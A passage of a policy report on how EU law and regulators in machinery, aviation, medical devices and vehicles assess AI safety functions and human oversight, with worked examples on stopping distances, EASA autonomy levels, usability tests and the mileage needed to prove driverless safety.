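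Some people in industry support outside checks. A guest speaker from Pilz, a company that makes safety equipment for machines, asked the expert group why manufacturers saw certification as a burden. He thought giving notified bodies a share in the decision was a good safety principle.

### A mobile robot, step by step

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse at up to 1.2 metres per second. It detects people with cameras and a neural network that the company trained and then froze.

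The company starts with the risk assessment. The main hazard is that the robot could hit someone or crush them against a rack. Foreseeable misuse includes workers stepping in front of the robot because they trust it to stop. The engineers also have to consider people who are kneeling, carrying large boxes or lying injured on the floor.

Manufacturers must first reduce the danger through the design, for example by lowering the machine's speed and rounding its edges. For the remaining risk, Annex III requires an autonomous mobile machine to operate in an enclosed zone, to have devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. A warehouse where people and robots share the aisles needs detection.

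The company cannot simply require everyone to wear a vest that the cameras recognise easily. Protective equipment for workers comes last in the order of measures, and a visitor without a vest would be in danger. The European Trade Union Institute told the Commission's expert group that some existing protective devices had required workers to wear special "detectable" clothing or connectors.

Next, the engineers define the safety function, which is the task the detection system must perform to reduce the risk. For example, the robot must stop before it touches a person in its path and stay still until the path is clear. "Avoid collisions" would be too vague to test. The definition must also state the speeds, loads, lighting and postures it applies to.

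The robot must detect people far enough away to stop in time. ISO 13855, an international standard on where to place safeguards, gives a formula for the minimum distance between a person and a hazard at the moment of detection:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*K* is the speed at which the person approaches, *T* is the time from detection until the machine stops, and *C* is an allowance for how far someone can reach before the system detects them. At a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds, the distance is 800 mm before *C* is added.

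This calculation assumes that the machine stays in one place. The robot also moves towards the person, so the company has to add the distance the robot travels. The next table assumes that the robot needs 0.2 seconds to detect someone and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop, and allows 850 mm for an outstretched arm.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 1,600 mm/s × 0.5 s | 800 mm |
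| Robot travels before braking | 1,200 mm/s × 0.2 s | 240 mm |
| Robot travels while braking | 1,200 mm/s × 0.3 s ÷ 2 | 180 mm |
| Allowance for reach | | 850 mm |
| Total | | 2,070 mm |

A small software change can have a large effect. If engineers try to reduce false alarms by making the network check two more images before the robot brakes, at ten images a second, the robot brakes 0.2 seconds later. In that time, the person and the robot get another 560 mm closer. If the robot instead waited two seconds for a remote supervisor to notice an alert and press stop, the extra distance would be 5.6 metres. The supervisor therefore cannot be part of this safety function, although they can stop a robot that keeps braking too late.

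### How reliable must the detection be?

Engineers commonly use ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems. It sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e, according to how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid the harm. A robot that could seriously injure people who are often in its path but can sometimes step aside would need level d. At that level, the function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours on average. At the upper limit, a warehouse running 100 robots for 6,000 hours a year each would have about one such failure every 20 months.

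This figure mainly describes faults such as a broken sensor or processor. A neural network can fail to detect a kneeling worker even when every part works, so the company has to measure missed detections separately. If each robot meets 20 people an hour and the company wants no more than one missed person per million hours, the network can miss at most one person in 20 million. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence, the company would need about 60 million varied encounters without a miss.

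No company is likely to stage that many tests. A company could instead use a conventional laser scanner for the emergency stop and let the AI cameras slow the robot down earlier. The standards organisations' representative at the 2025 meeting said that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems. Combining the scanner and cameras can be safer, but the company might then describe the cameras as a convenience feature to keep them out of Part A. An examiner or authority should check whether the risk assessment relies on the cameras. If it relies on them to detect workers the scanner cannot see, they perform a safety function regardless of how the company describes them.

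IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, listed two relevant technical reports in a November 2026 update. ISO/TR 22100-5 covers machine learning in the risk assessment of machinery, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes risk factors and methods for using AI in safety functions. Both are useful guidance, but following them does not create a legal presumption that the robot is safe.

### The file and the examination

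The company puts its evidence into the technical file. For this robot, the file should contain the risk assessment, the stopping tests with full loads and worn wheels, and the rate of missed detections for each posture and lighting condition. Where appropriate, the file must also describe the system's capabilities, limitations and data, and how the company developed, tested and validated the system. The instructions for the warehouse company must describe the remaining risks and any training its staff need.

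If the detection system falls under Part A and the company chooses a type examination, a notified body reviews the file and examines a specimen of the robot. If the company has not used harmonised standards, the body must test whether the company's own solutions meet the requirements. It could try postures missing from the training pictures, or dim the lights until the robot stops recognising people. The certificate lasts for at most five years. If the company retrains the network in a way that could affect safety, it needs additional approval from the notified body, even after the first sale.

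The notified body has to examine only the built-in AI system, so the manufacturer may be left to assess the supervisor's screen and alarms itself. The notified body could confirm that the robot detects people well while nobody outside the manufacturer checks whether a supervisor can tell that a camera is dirty. The notified body also needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report, so the warehouse company and its workers may never see what it tested.

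### What the Commission still has to decide

The delegated act due by August 2028 must reflect the relevant parts of Article 14, and the Commission has the most work to do where Annex III has gaps. The most urgent gap concerns machines with a driver on board. The Commission could require two measures that would not delay emergency braking. A forklift would have to alert its driver when detection has become unreliable and limit its speed until someone fixes the problem, and the manufacturer would have to warn drivers about known weaknesses, such as poor detection of kneeling people.

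Overriding will be harder to settle. If the Commission copied Article 14's wording unchanged, it might seem to require that supervisors be able to overrule the robot's detection of a person. That would conflict with the rule that the robot performs its safety functions itself. A sensible solution would let supervisors stop a robot, reject its route or take it out of service, but not make it drive on while it detects someone in its path. If the robot mistakes an object such as a coat for a person, someone can go over and move the object.

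The Commission must also decide what evidence a manufacturer needs. A requirement to make supervisors aware of automation bias would achieve little if a sentence in the manual were enough to meet it. The manufacturer could instead run simulated shifts in which one camera gradually becomes blocked, and record how many supervisors notice and how long they take. Such trials could also show how many robots one person can supervise, a number the regulation does not limit.

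The act can add requirements to Annex III, but Annex I determines who needs a notified body. The Commission has a separate power to change Annex I, for which it must consult experts and assess the likelihood and severity of harm. It could use this power to add frozen models that perform safety functions. Otherwise, even a well-written oversight requirement might not apply to many of the robots and forklifts that use AI to detect people.

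## How do aircraft and medical-device regulators handle the same question?

Machinery law gives the Commission few examples of how a manufacturer could prove that people can supervise its product. Aviation and medicine have more experience with this. Pilots try out a new cockpit in a simulator, and nurses program a new infusion pump for an imaginary patient, before regulators approve it.

### Aviation grades AI by the authority left to people

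The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's technical aviation rules. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA graded AI by how much authority the pilot, air traffic controller or other user keeps. Between the user and the AI, whoever can make a decision without the other's approval has authority over it.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority of the user | Example |
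|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Collects or analyses information | Full | Points out nearby aircraft |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Suggests an airport to divert to |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the user can check every decision and step in | Full | Sets up the aircraft for landing |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with the user | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it after an alert | Limited | One operator supervises several drones |
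| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Fully autonomous flight |

In EASA's classification of AI, Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is human-AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) added a Level 0 for AI that processes information in the background and has no link to decisions.

A system's level stays the same throughout a flight. The manufacturer must classify the system by the most authority it can ever have, and choose the higher level if in doubt. The manufacturer therefore can't claim a lower level by arguing that pilots will usually watch the system more closely than required.

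The manufacturer also has to assess separately how much harm a failure could cause. A Level 1A display leaves every decision to the pilot, but it can still contribute to a collision if it fails to show another aircraft. EASA wrote that it would not initially accept machine learning in aircraft parts that need either of the two strictest levels of development assurance, which are generally for parts whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. Vehicle and machinery laws set no such limit, so a carmaker may use machine learning to detect pedestrians if the system passes approval.

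### How oversight and explanation change with the level

At Level 1A, EASA considers its existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. From Level 1B, the user also needs the AI's suggestion explained well enough to judge it. If the system proposes diverting to another airport, the pilot may need to know which weather report it used and how it weighed fuel against distance.

Level 2 systems also act, so they must report their actions to the user. The guidance adds objectives for dividing tasks between the user and the AI, communicating, and recovering from errors. At Level 3A, the operator needs enough information to decide whether to override the system after an alert. Level 3B systems have no user, but engineers and accident investigators still need explanations.

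EASA advises short explanations when time is critical, because the user has to absorb them while doing something else. For example, if there is smoke in the cabin, "nearest suitable runway" may be more useful than a ranked list of six airports.

Some of the guidance applies at every level. The manufacturer should involve user representatives from planning to certification, and assess whether the system could make people rely on it too much or lose their skills. The system should record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it and the user did before an accident. Organisations that use the system should have access to the data they need to monitor its safety. An airline could then look for a trend in near misses, whereas machinery law gives a warehouse company no right to a self-evolving forklift's decision record.

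### Testing a cockpit with pilots

Rules on cockpit usability are older than EASA's work on AI. For large aeroplanes, the specification CS 25.1302 requires manufacturers to design the cockpit so that it causes as few crew errors as possible and lets the crew manage the errors they still make.

To show this, manufacturers commonly have pilots fly normal and abnormal situations in a simulator while specialists observe. For example, a pilot might have to notice that the autopilot has changed mode during a busy approach. EASA considers it impossible to predict the probability of crew errors, so manufacturers use these evaluations to look for weaknesses in the design, not to produce an error rate for their failure calculations.

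Aviation rules are less consistent for equipment on the ground. EASA acknowledged that the EU's main regulation on air traffic management has no requirement to consider human factors in equipment design. A new AI tool for air traffic controllers needs a safety assessment that covers the people involved, but the regulation doesn't require the kind of usability evidence that a cockpit needs.

### Learning assurance

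Aircraft software engineers normally trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They cannot do this with a trained network, so EASA extended the method to the data and the training. It calls the result learning assurance. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, the main steps would be:

1. Define the conditions in which the system must work, such as the light, the weather and the types of runway.
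2. Set requirements for the data, and check that the images cover those conditions.
3. Divide the images into sets for training, for tuning and for the final test, and keep the test images independent.
4. Train the network, then measure its performance on the test images and in adverse conditions, such as rain on the lens.
5. Repeat the tests after converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its behaviour.
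6. Make the system check in operation whether its inputs are still within the defined conditions, and indicate how confident it is in its output.

EASA also wants manufacturers of more critical systems to give a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data than in the tests. In one simple version, if a network makes errors in a share *p* of *n* independent test cases, then with 95 percent confidence its true error rate is at most

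*p* + √(ln 20 / 2*n*).

With 15,000 test images, the second term is one percentage point. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take 1.5 million images. The formula holds only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture in service, so a bound calculated from clear-weather images would be of little use in fog.

How much of this work the manufacturer must do depends mainly on how dangerous a failure would be. The manufacturer must check the data even when the pilot stays in full control.

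### Guidance and the proposed rules

None of these levels or objectives is binding yet. EASA wrote its concept papers to give manufacturers an early idea of what it might expect. It began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA presented the proposal as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the agency must take into account because aviation is in Section B. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

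The public could comment until March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal would apply the general requirements to particular fields, such as aircraft design and airports. EASA had planned it for 2026 but had not released it as of September.

Level 3 is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft of its next concept paper, which covers advanced automation for the first time, and took comments until 12 August. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In "remote oversight", a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In "delegated oversight", an independent technical system monitors the AI in the person's place. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

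The article requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system. Delegating oversight to an independent monitor is hard to reconcile with that wording because the monitor is a machine, even though it can be an excellent safeguard. EASA has some room to adapt the requirement, as with other Section B products.

Pilots' associations oppose giving AI this much authority. African Pilot (2026) reported that the European Cockpit Association and its international counterpart, IFALPA, want AI to remain a support tool and people to keep command and make the final decisions. Their members' jobs are at stake, especially if a virtual co-pilot replaces a human one. But a second pilot can also notice the first one's mistakes, so a manufacturer would have to show that the AI does this at least as well.

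### Usability tests for medical devices

EU medical-device law requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account the users' training and surroundings. Many manufacturers follow the international standard IEC 62366-1, which sets out a process called usability engineering. Suppose a company develops software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of a radiologist's list.

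The company first describes who will use the software and where. It then lists the mistakes that could harm a patient, such as overlooking a message that the software could not analyse a scan. It tries early versions with a few users and improves the design. In the final test, representative users work in realistic conditions on the critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. For this software, the users might be radiologists working through a queue of scans while the telephone rings. Observers count the errors and near misses and ask each participant what went wrong.

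The standard sets no maximum error rate. The company has to find the cause of each error and decide whether a better design would reduce the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The table shows the chance that a problem appears at least once in a test of that size.

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that at least one of 15 participants makes it |
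|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

These tests are therefore good at finding common design faults but cannot show that a dangerous error is rare. If 15 people make no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 18 percent.

The notified body usually reads the company's plan and results instead of watching the test, and can ask for more evidence. It examines the documentation for every device in the highest risk class, but usually for only a sample of devices in the middle classes, which include much diagnostic software. It may therefore certify a medium-risk device without reading that device's usability test records.

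### What Article 14 adds

Medical devices remain in Section A, so Article 14 will apply directly to those with high-risk AI, unless the Commission limits it under Article 2(13). In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts, published guidance on applying the AI Act and medical-device law together (European Commission, *MDCG 2025-6*, 2025). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the group considers that both laws require documentation of usability engineering, and that human oversight belongs with risk management. A company can therefore use much of the same evidence for both.

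However, an ordinary usability test may miss automation bias, the main concern of Article 14. If the software overlooks a bleed and the radiologist leaves the scan at the bottom of the list, the radiologist has used the product as intended, so observers might record no error even though the patient waits too long for treatment. To test for automation bias, the company would have to include scans that the software gets wrong and compare how radiologists perform with and without the software. Like the approval tests of driver assistance, this would still reveal little about the effects of long use.

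Surgical robots may fall under two sets of rules. *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, by the law firm Sidley, suggests that AI for moving the arm or avoiding collisions could arguably count as machinery, while AI that recognises tissue would count as part of the medical device. The surgeon oversees both at once, so separate assessments could overlook a confusing combination of alarms. Sidley advises manufacturers to assume that the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to clinically relevant functions.

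### A diagnosis without a doctor's review

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No clinician has to interpret the images or check the result.

The company tested the software together with the kind of people who would use it. Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of photographing eyes received four hours of training. The software obtained usable images from about 96 percent of the patients. It detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not.

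Several limits helped to justify leaving out the clinician. The software rejects poor images, so the operator can take them again. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss need a specialist anyway, so the software is not meant for them. A specialist examines everyone the software refers, which corrects false alarms. The 25 missed patients had no such protection, because a negative result comes with advice to return in a year. But the disease usually develops slowly, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have had no eye examination.

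The FDA also requires manufacturers of this type of device to provide a training programme and test its effect on how well users perform. In Europe, Article 14 would also require someone at the practice to be able to disregard the result, for example by referring a patient who mentions blurred vision after the software has cleared them.

The case shows that a regulator can accept automated decisions without individual review if it has good evidence and the consequences of an error are limited. It gives much weaker support for doing the same with a forklift, because a follow-up a year later cannot correct a failure to detect a pedestrian.

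### What vehicles and machinery could borrow

| Product | Is human performance measured before approval? | Does the duty change with autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Yes for large aeroplanes' cockpits, mainly to find design weaknesses; less consistently in air traffic control | Yes in EASA's guidance, with six levels from 1A to 3B |
| Medical devices | Yes, in tests with representative users | No fixed levels; the risk class depends largely on possible harm, and Article 14 will add autonomy |
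| Vehicles | Rarely with ordinary drivers | Yes, with separate rules for driver assistance, automated lane keeping and driverless vehicles |
| Machinery | Not as a general requirement | Partly, with extra duties for driverless and self-evolving machines |

Vehicle law already adjusts people's duties to how autonomous the vehicle is, so carmakers can learn more from the usability tests than from EASA's levels. A manufacturer could recruit ordinary car owners, let them use driver assistance for three months, and then measure on a test track how many notice when the car stops following its lane. Fifteen owners would be enough to reveal a common misunderstanding, but comparing crash risks would take far more.

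EASA's rule of classifying a system by its greatest authority would be useful for machinery. A truck that normally needs a supervisor's approval to move but can proceed without it when the connection fails would have to meet the requirements for driving alone. Manufacturers could also adopt the check that inputs are still within tested conditions, so that a truck would slow down where the warehouse is darker than in any of its test images.

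Other safeguards depend on professional users. Airline pilots hold a licence for the type of aircraft they fly and usually take a proficiency check every six months. In a hospital, colleagues can question a result, and there may be time for a second test. A private driver may get a short explanation from the dealer and never practise taking over from the system. EASA advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The same system's demands could be realistic for a trained crew but not for a car owner.

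Forklift drivers are somewhere in between. Their employer can train them on the actual truck, repeat the training every year and take the truck away from anyone who fails. A manufacturer that relies on this training should run its tests with drivers who have had no other, as the makers of IDx-DR did with staff who had never photographed an eye before their training.

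## Can checks on development replace human control in use?

Usability tests show how well people supervise a product. A manufacturer would need them much less if it could prove before approval that the product is safe without supervision. CLEPA's 2020 proposal to verify a vehicle's decision-making in advance assumes that such proof is possible. Engineers can prove a good deal about common situations before approval, but fatal failures are rare, and some occur in conditions that nobody thought to test.

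### Controls and tests

*Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts ways of verifying compliance with the AI Act by method and target. The method can be a control, which checks documents, procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. The target can be the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. The table applies the eight combinations to a forklift with AI braking.

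| Target | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Record where each picture came from and who labelled it | Count the pictures of kneeling people; relabel a sample and compare |
| Model | Document the network's design and keep every version | Measure missed detections by posture and lighting |
| Process | Name the manager who can block a release; audit the risk assessment | Cut the camera feed during a trial and see whether the fault procedure works |
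| Final product | Confirm that the brake pedal works without the software | Push a dummy into the truck's path; measure how many drivers notice a blocked camera |

Buscemi and colleagues list seven methods of human oversight for an assessor to check: manual override, supervisory control, organisational governance, informed consent, user preferences, a way to opt in or out, and audit trails. All seven are controls on the process, the final product or both, and none is a test. The three about consent and preferences go beyond Article 14, which mentions neither. An assessor who followed the list would confirm that a driver can take control but would not measure how often drivers do so in time.

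Their worked example is software that detects cyberattacks inside connected cars, from a project with a Swedish car manufacturer. They define manual override as an operator's ability to take control "at any time during operation", but their evidence for it in the example is that engineers and operators can override the software's decisions and correct labels "during development". An assessor who accepted this evidence would approve oversight in use based on what people did before the sale.

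Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that matching legal duties to methods takes judgement and that each sector will have to adapt their framework. The simplest adaptation for vehicles and machinery would be to add the missing tests of human performance.

### How many miles without a death?

The most direct way to show that a car needs no supervision is to let it drive unsupervised and count the deaths. Suppose it causes *r* deaths per mile on average, and each mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a very small *r*, this is almost exactly e^(−*rn*).

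If the cars complete *n* miles without a death, the company can rule out a death rate of *r* or higher with 95 percent confidence once that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

When RAND, a US research organisation, published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), American drivers had a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to a passage that Smith (2018) quoted to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. By the same formula, a company would need 30 million hours to demonstrate that its driverless vehicles meet the EU's target.

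A death during the test does not prove that the car is worse than human drivers, but it lengthens the test:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Many good cars would also fail the test. A car as safe as the average driver would have a 5 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a car would have to be about 13 times safer than the average driver. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent lower death rate, but criticises the statistical method behind such estimates as inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

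Ladkin (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that aerospace engineers had published similar arguments almost 25 years before RAND. In the same exchange, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND work dated because researchers have since found more reasons why such a calculation may not prove a vehicle acceptably safe.

If a test driver takes over whenever the car makes a dangerous mistake, the test record reflects how the car and driver performed together. The company cannot use that record to argue that the driver is unnecessary.

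### What driverless fleets have shown

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take less driving to measure. RAND put the American rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the formula above, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher.

Waymo's driverless taxis had passed that distance by 2023. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) studied 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver, either in the car or remotely. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about three crashes. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the total had reached 271 million miles by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing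 Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had more than 1,000.

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

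This is the best evidence that a vehicle can do without a person supervising each driving decision, but it is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would greatly change the comparison. Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but fatal crashes often happen at higher speeds and may have different causes.

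The evidence also came from 271 million driverless miles in cars that were already carrying passengers, so no approval authority could have seen it before the service began. Fleet data can therefore justify expanding a service or reducing supervision later, but the first approval has to rely on something else.

### Simulation and scenario tests

Engineers can shorten the test by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 100,000 miles, and the company wants this situation to cause at most one crash per 100 million miles. The car must then fail in no more than one of every 1,000 such encounters. By the same formula, about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure would demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence, whereas ordinary driving would take 300 million miles.

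A simulator can run 3,000 encounters quickly, but the time saving depends on several assumptions. If pedestrians step out once in every 10,000 miles rather than every 100,000, the same failure rate will cause ten times as many crashes. The software must also respond to simulated images as it would to real ones, including those affected by glare, rain or dirt on the lens. And if the 3,000 encounters are small variations on 20 originals, they provide far less information than 3,000 independent encounters would.

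The company then adds up the risk from every situation on its list:

total risk = Σ (how often each situation occurs × how often the car fails in it) + risk from situations not on the list

Scenario tests can reduce the uncertainty in the sum, but they do not measure the last term. The International Transport Forum notes that scenario tests can provide assurance for common situations but are harder to use for rare ones, for which there is little data. Engineers can generate artificial data to fill the gap, but the Forum warns that this may introduce new biases. The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles reflect these limits by requiring safety documents from the manufacturer as well as tests.

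Even a condition as obvious as darkness can take years to enter an official test. The woman in Tempe was hit at night in 2018. In November 2026, a UN working group on emergency braking agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The new requirements are due to take effect in September 2028, followed by a transition of two or three years.

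### Freezing the software

According to the industry's 2023 paper to the UN vehicle forum, carmakers freeze their software after testing it and before installing it in cars. A car on the road therefore keeps running the tested version until the next update.

In *Current status on the interplay of AI, vehicle safety and responsible AI*, a presentation for Volvo Cars and the carmakers' organisation OICA, Abate describes how manufacturers update the software in cars already in use. The manufacturer develops an update using data the cars collect on how their software performs. If the update affects a function covered by type approval, the manufacturer tests it, a technical service tests it again, and the authority approves it before the manufacturer sends it to the cars. The software also gets a new identification number, so that inspectors can tell which version a car is running. UN Regulation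 156 governs this process.

OICA's expert had already agreed in 2022 that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval before deployment. The expert was discussing *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper from FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations.

The discussion recorded with CLEPA and OICA's paper shows that governments already had doubts in 2023 about the industry's claim that existing rules still worked for machine learning as it was then used. The United Kingdom thought regulators had to consider the specific challenges of testing software developed by machine learning. Japan was concerned about what happens after deployment, and the European Commission thought monitoring and reporting during use could be beneficial. France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it.

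Freezing the software stops it from learning by itself on the road, but does not show that the tests were good enough or that an examiner knew how to judge them. The industry's claim is also out of date. By 2026, Tesla needed exemptions partly because its single driving system did not fit the rules.

### The UN forum's guidance

In June 2024 the forum adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). The document recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and avoid updates that significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. OICA, an industry group, drafted it as a resolution with help from the forum's secretariat, but governments downgraded it to guidance because it was not mature enough.

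The guidance left examiners without a method. Britain's transport department (DfT) pointed out in its submission *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) that several UN regulations, including those on emergency braking and driver assistance, require a functional safety assessment, but that the UN has no framework for assessing AI within such systems. OICA replied that any new working group should adapt existing national and regional AI rules to vehicles and not invent additional requirements.

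The UK and Germany's *AI* (2025), a proposal to set up the group, said more bluntly that approval authorities and technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. This is a serious problem for replacing supervision with development-stage checks, because an outside examiner has to be able to tell good development from bad. The forum created the group in March 2025. A year later, Sweden was still asking the forum to clarify, in the longer term, how authorities should assess AI.

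By April 2026 the group had catalogued 23 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs, including insufficient test coverage and concept drift, in which the world changes until the patterns the software learned no longer hold. Britain proposed adding organisational risks, such as a lack of independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. In its draft from that month, the group also noted that current rules may need evaluation to address the testing and updating of AI, a more cautious position than the industry took in 2023.

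In June, UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) described the reference document as unfinished, and the group asked for another year. The group is now reorganising the draft and has to submit it for WP.29's June 2027 session. The document will give manufacturers and authorities examples of good practice but will not set binding requirements.

Also in June 2026, the forum adopted its global rules for automated driving systems, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) praises the rules as "strictly technology-neutral". Such rules can outlast a particular kind of software, but an examiner deciding whether a neural network meets them still needs to know what evidence to ask for.

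### Updates and unfamiliar conditions

After each update, it is uncertain how much of the old evidence still applies. A fleet that drives five million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks would cover 30 million miles with each version. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, they would show only that the version's rate is below 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times RAND's figure for human drivers. No version would reach the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that its rate is no higher than that figure.

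Miles driven by earlier versions should still count as evidence, since most updates leave much of the system's behaviour unchanged, but the company has to show that they do. It can run both versions on the same recorded journeys, examine every case where their decisions differ, and repeat the tests that earlier versions failed. The words "significantly change" in the UN guidance are open to dispute, because a retrained network may differ slightly in thousands of places without any single change that looks significant.

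Updates can also make supervision harder. A forklift driver who has learned that the truck detects people late in a dark aisle will slow down there. If an update fixes this but makes the software worse at recognising people carrying boxes, the driver's experience becomes misleading. The manufacturer should therefore test what drivers understand after an update, as well as how the truck performs.

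Freezing a vehicle's software does not stop its surroundings from changing. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. A good overall record can hide such a weakness. If a car did 0.1 percent of its driving in construction zones and its crash rate there were ten times its rate elsewhere, those zones would raise its overall rate by less than 1 percent.

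No one in a control room could have supervised every steering decision in those zones, but people could still recognise the pattern and take the cars off the freeways. The EU's expert group on AI would have called this "human in command", since people decided where to use the system. Such control requires someone to collect reports of incidents and have the authority to restrict the service, and tests before approval cannot replace either.

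### How to test oversight itself

If a product still depends on people, an assessor needs to know whether they can carry out the oversight described in Article 14. Langer and colleagues compare checklists with experiments on real overseers. The table shows how both methods would apply to the forklift, as well as an intermediate one in which the assessor operates the controls.

| Method | What the assessor does | Cost | Main weakness |
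|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Confirms that drivers had training, that the manual warns of overreliance and that a stop control exists | Low | Every answer can be yes even if drivers miss most failures |
| Inspection of the controls | Blocks a camera, times the warning and presses the stop control | Moderate | The assessor knows the fault is coming |
| Experiment with drivers | Lets drivers work normally, then makes the software miss a dummy | High | Results may not apply to another warehouse or a later version |

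A longer checklist is not necessarily better. Langer and colleagues note that an assessor could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, without ever completing the list. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify its choice afterwards as the best available.

In an experiment, people oversee the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice errors, step in when necessary and override only the wrong outputs. The last measure matters because a driver who brakes whenever the software might be wrong would catch all its mistakes but make the truck useless.

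Suppose 60 forklift drivers each work a normal shift on a closed course, and near the end the software fails to brake for a dummy. If 48 of them brake in time, the observed success rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 88 percent. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 90 percent, the company would need about 200 drivers for each design. It could save money by staging several failures in each shift, but drivers would then come to expect them and watch more carefully than they do at work.

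Researchers also need expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction to plan such a study and interpret the results. Langer and colleagues warn that the cost could be an undue burden and that nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the tests after updates or changes of staff. The uncertainty about compliance is itself a problem for small companies, which may have no specialists to resolve it.

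One proposal is to run an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be safer to choose the test according to how much the product relies on its operator for safety. If a forklift has a separate laser scanner that stops it, a checklist and an inspection of the controls may be enough. If the driver is the only protection when the cameras fail, the manufacturer should have to measure how drivers perform.

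Article 14 sets no pass mark, and an 80 percent success rate means little by itself. Suppose the software misses one person in 10,000 and the driver catches 80 percent of those misses, so that together they miss one in 50,000. If the software fails mainly in dark aisles, where the driver cannot see well either, the driver may catch only 20 percent, and the combined rate rises to one in 12,500. The experiment must therefore measure how drivers perform in the conditions where the software is likely to fail.

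### Joining the evidence in a safety case

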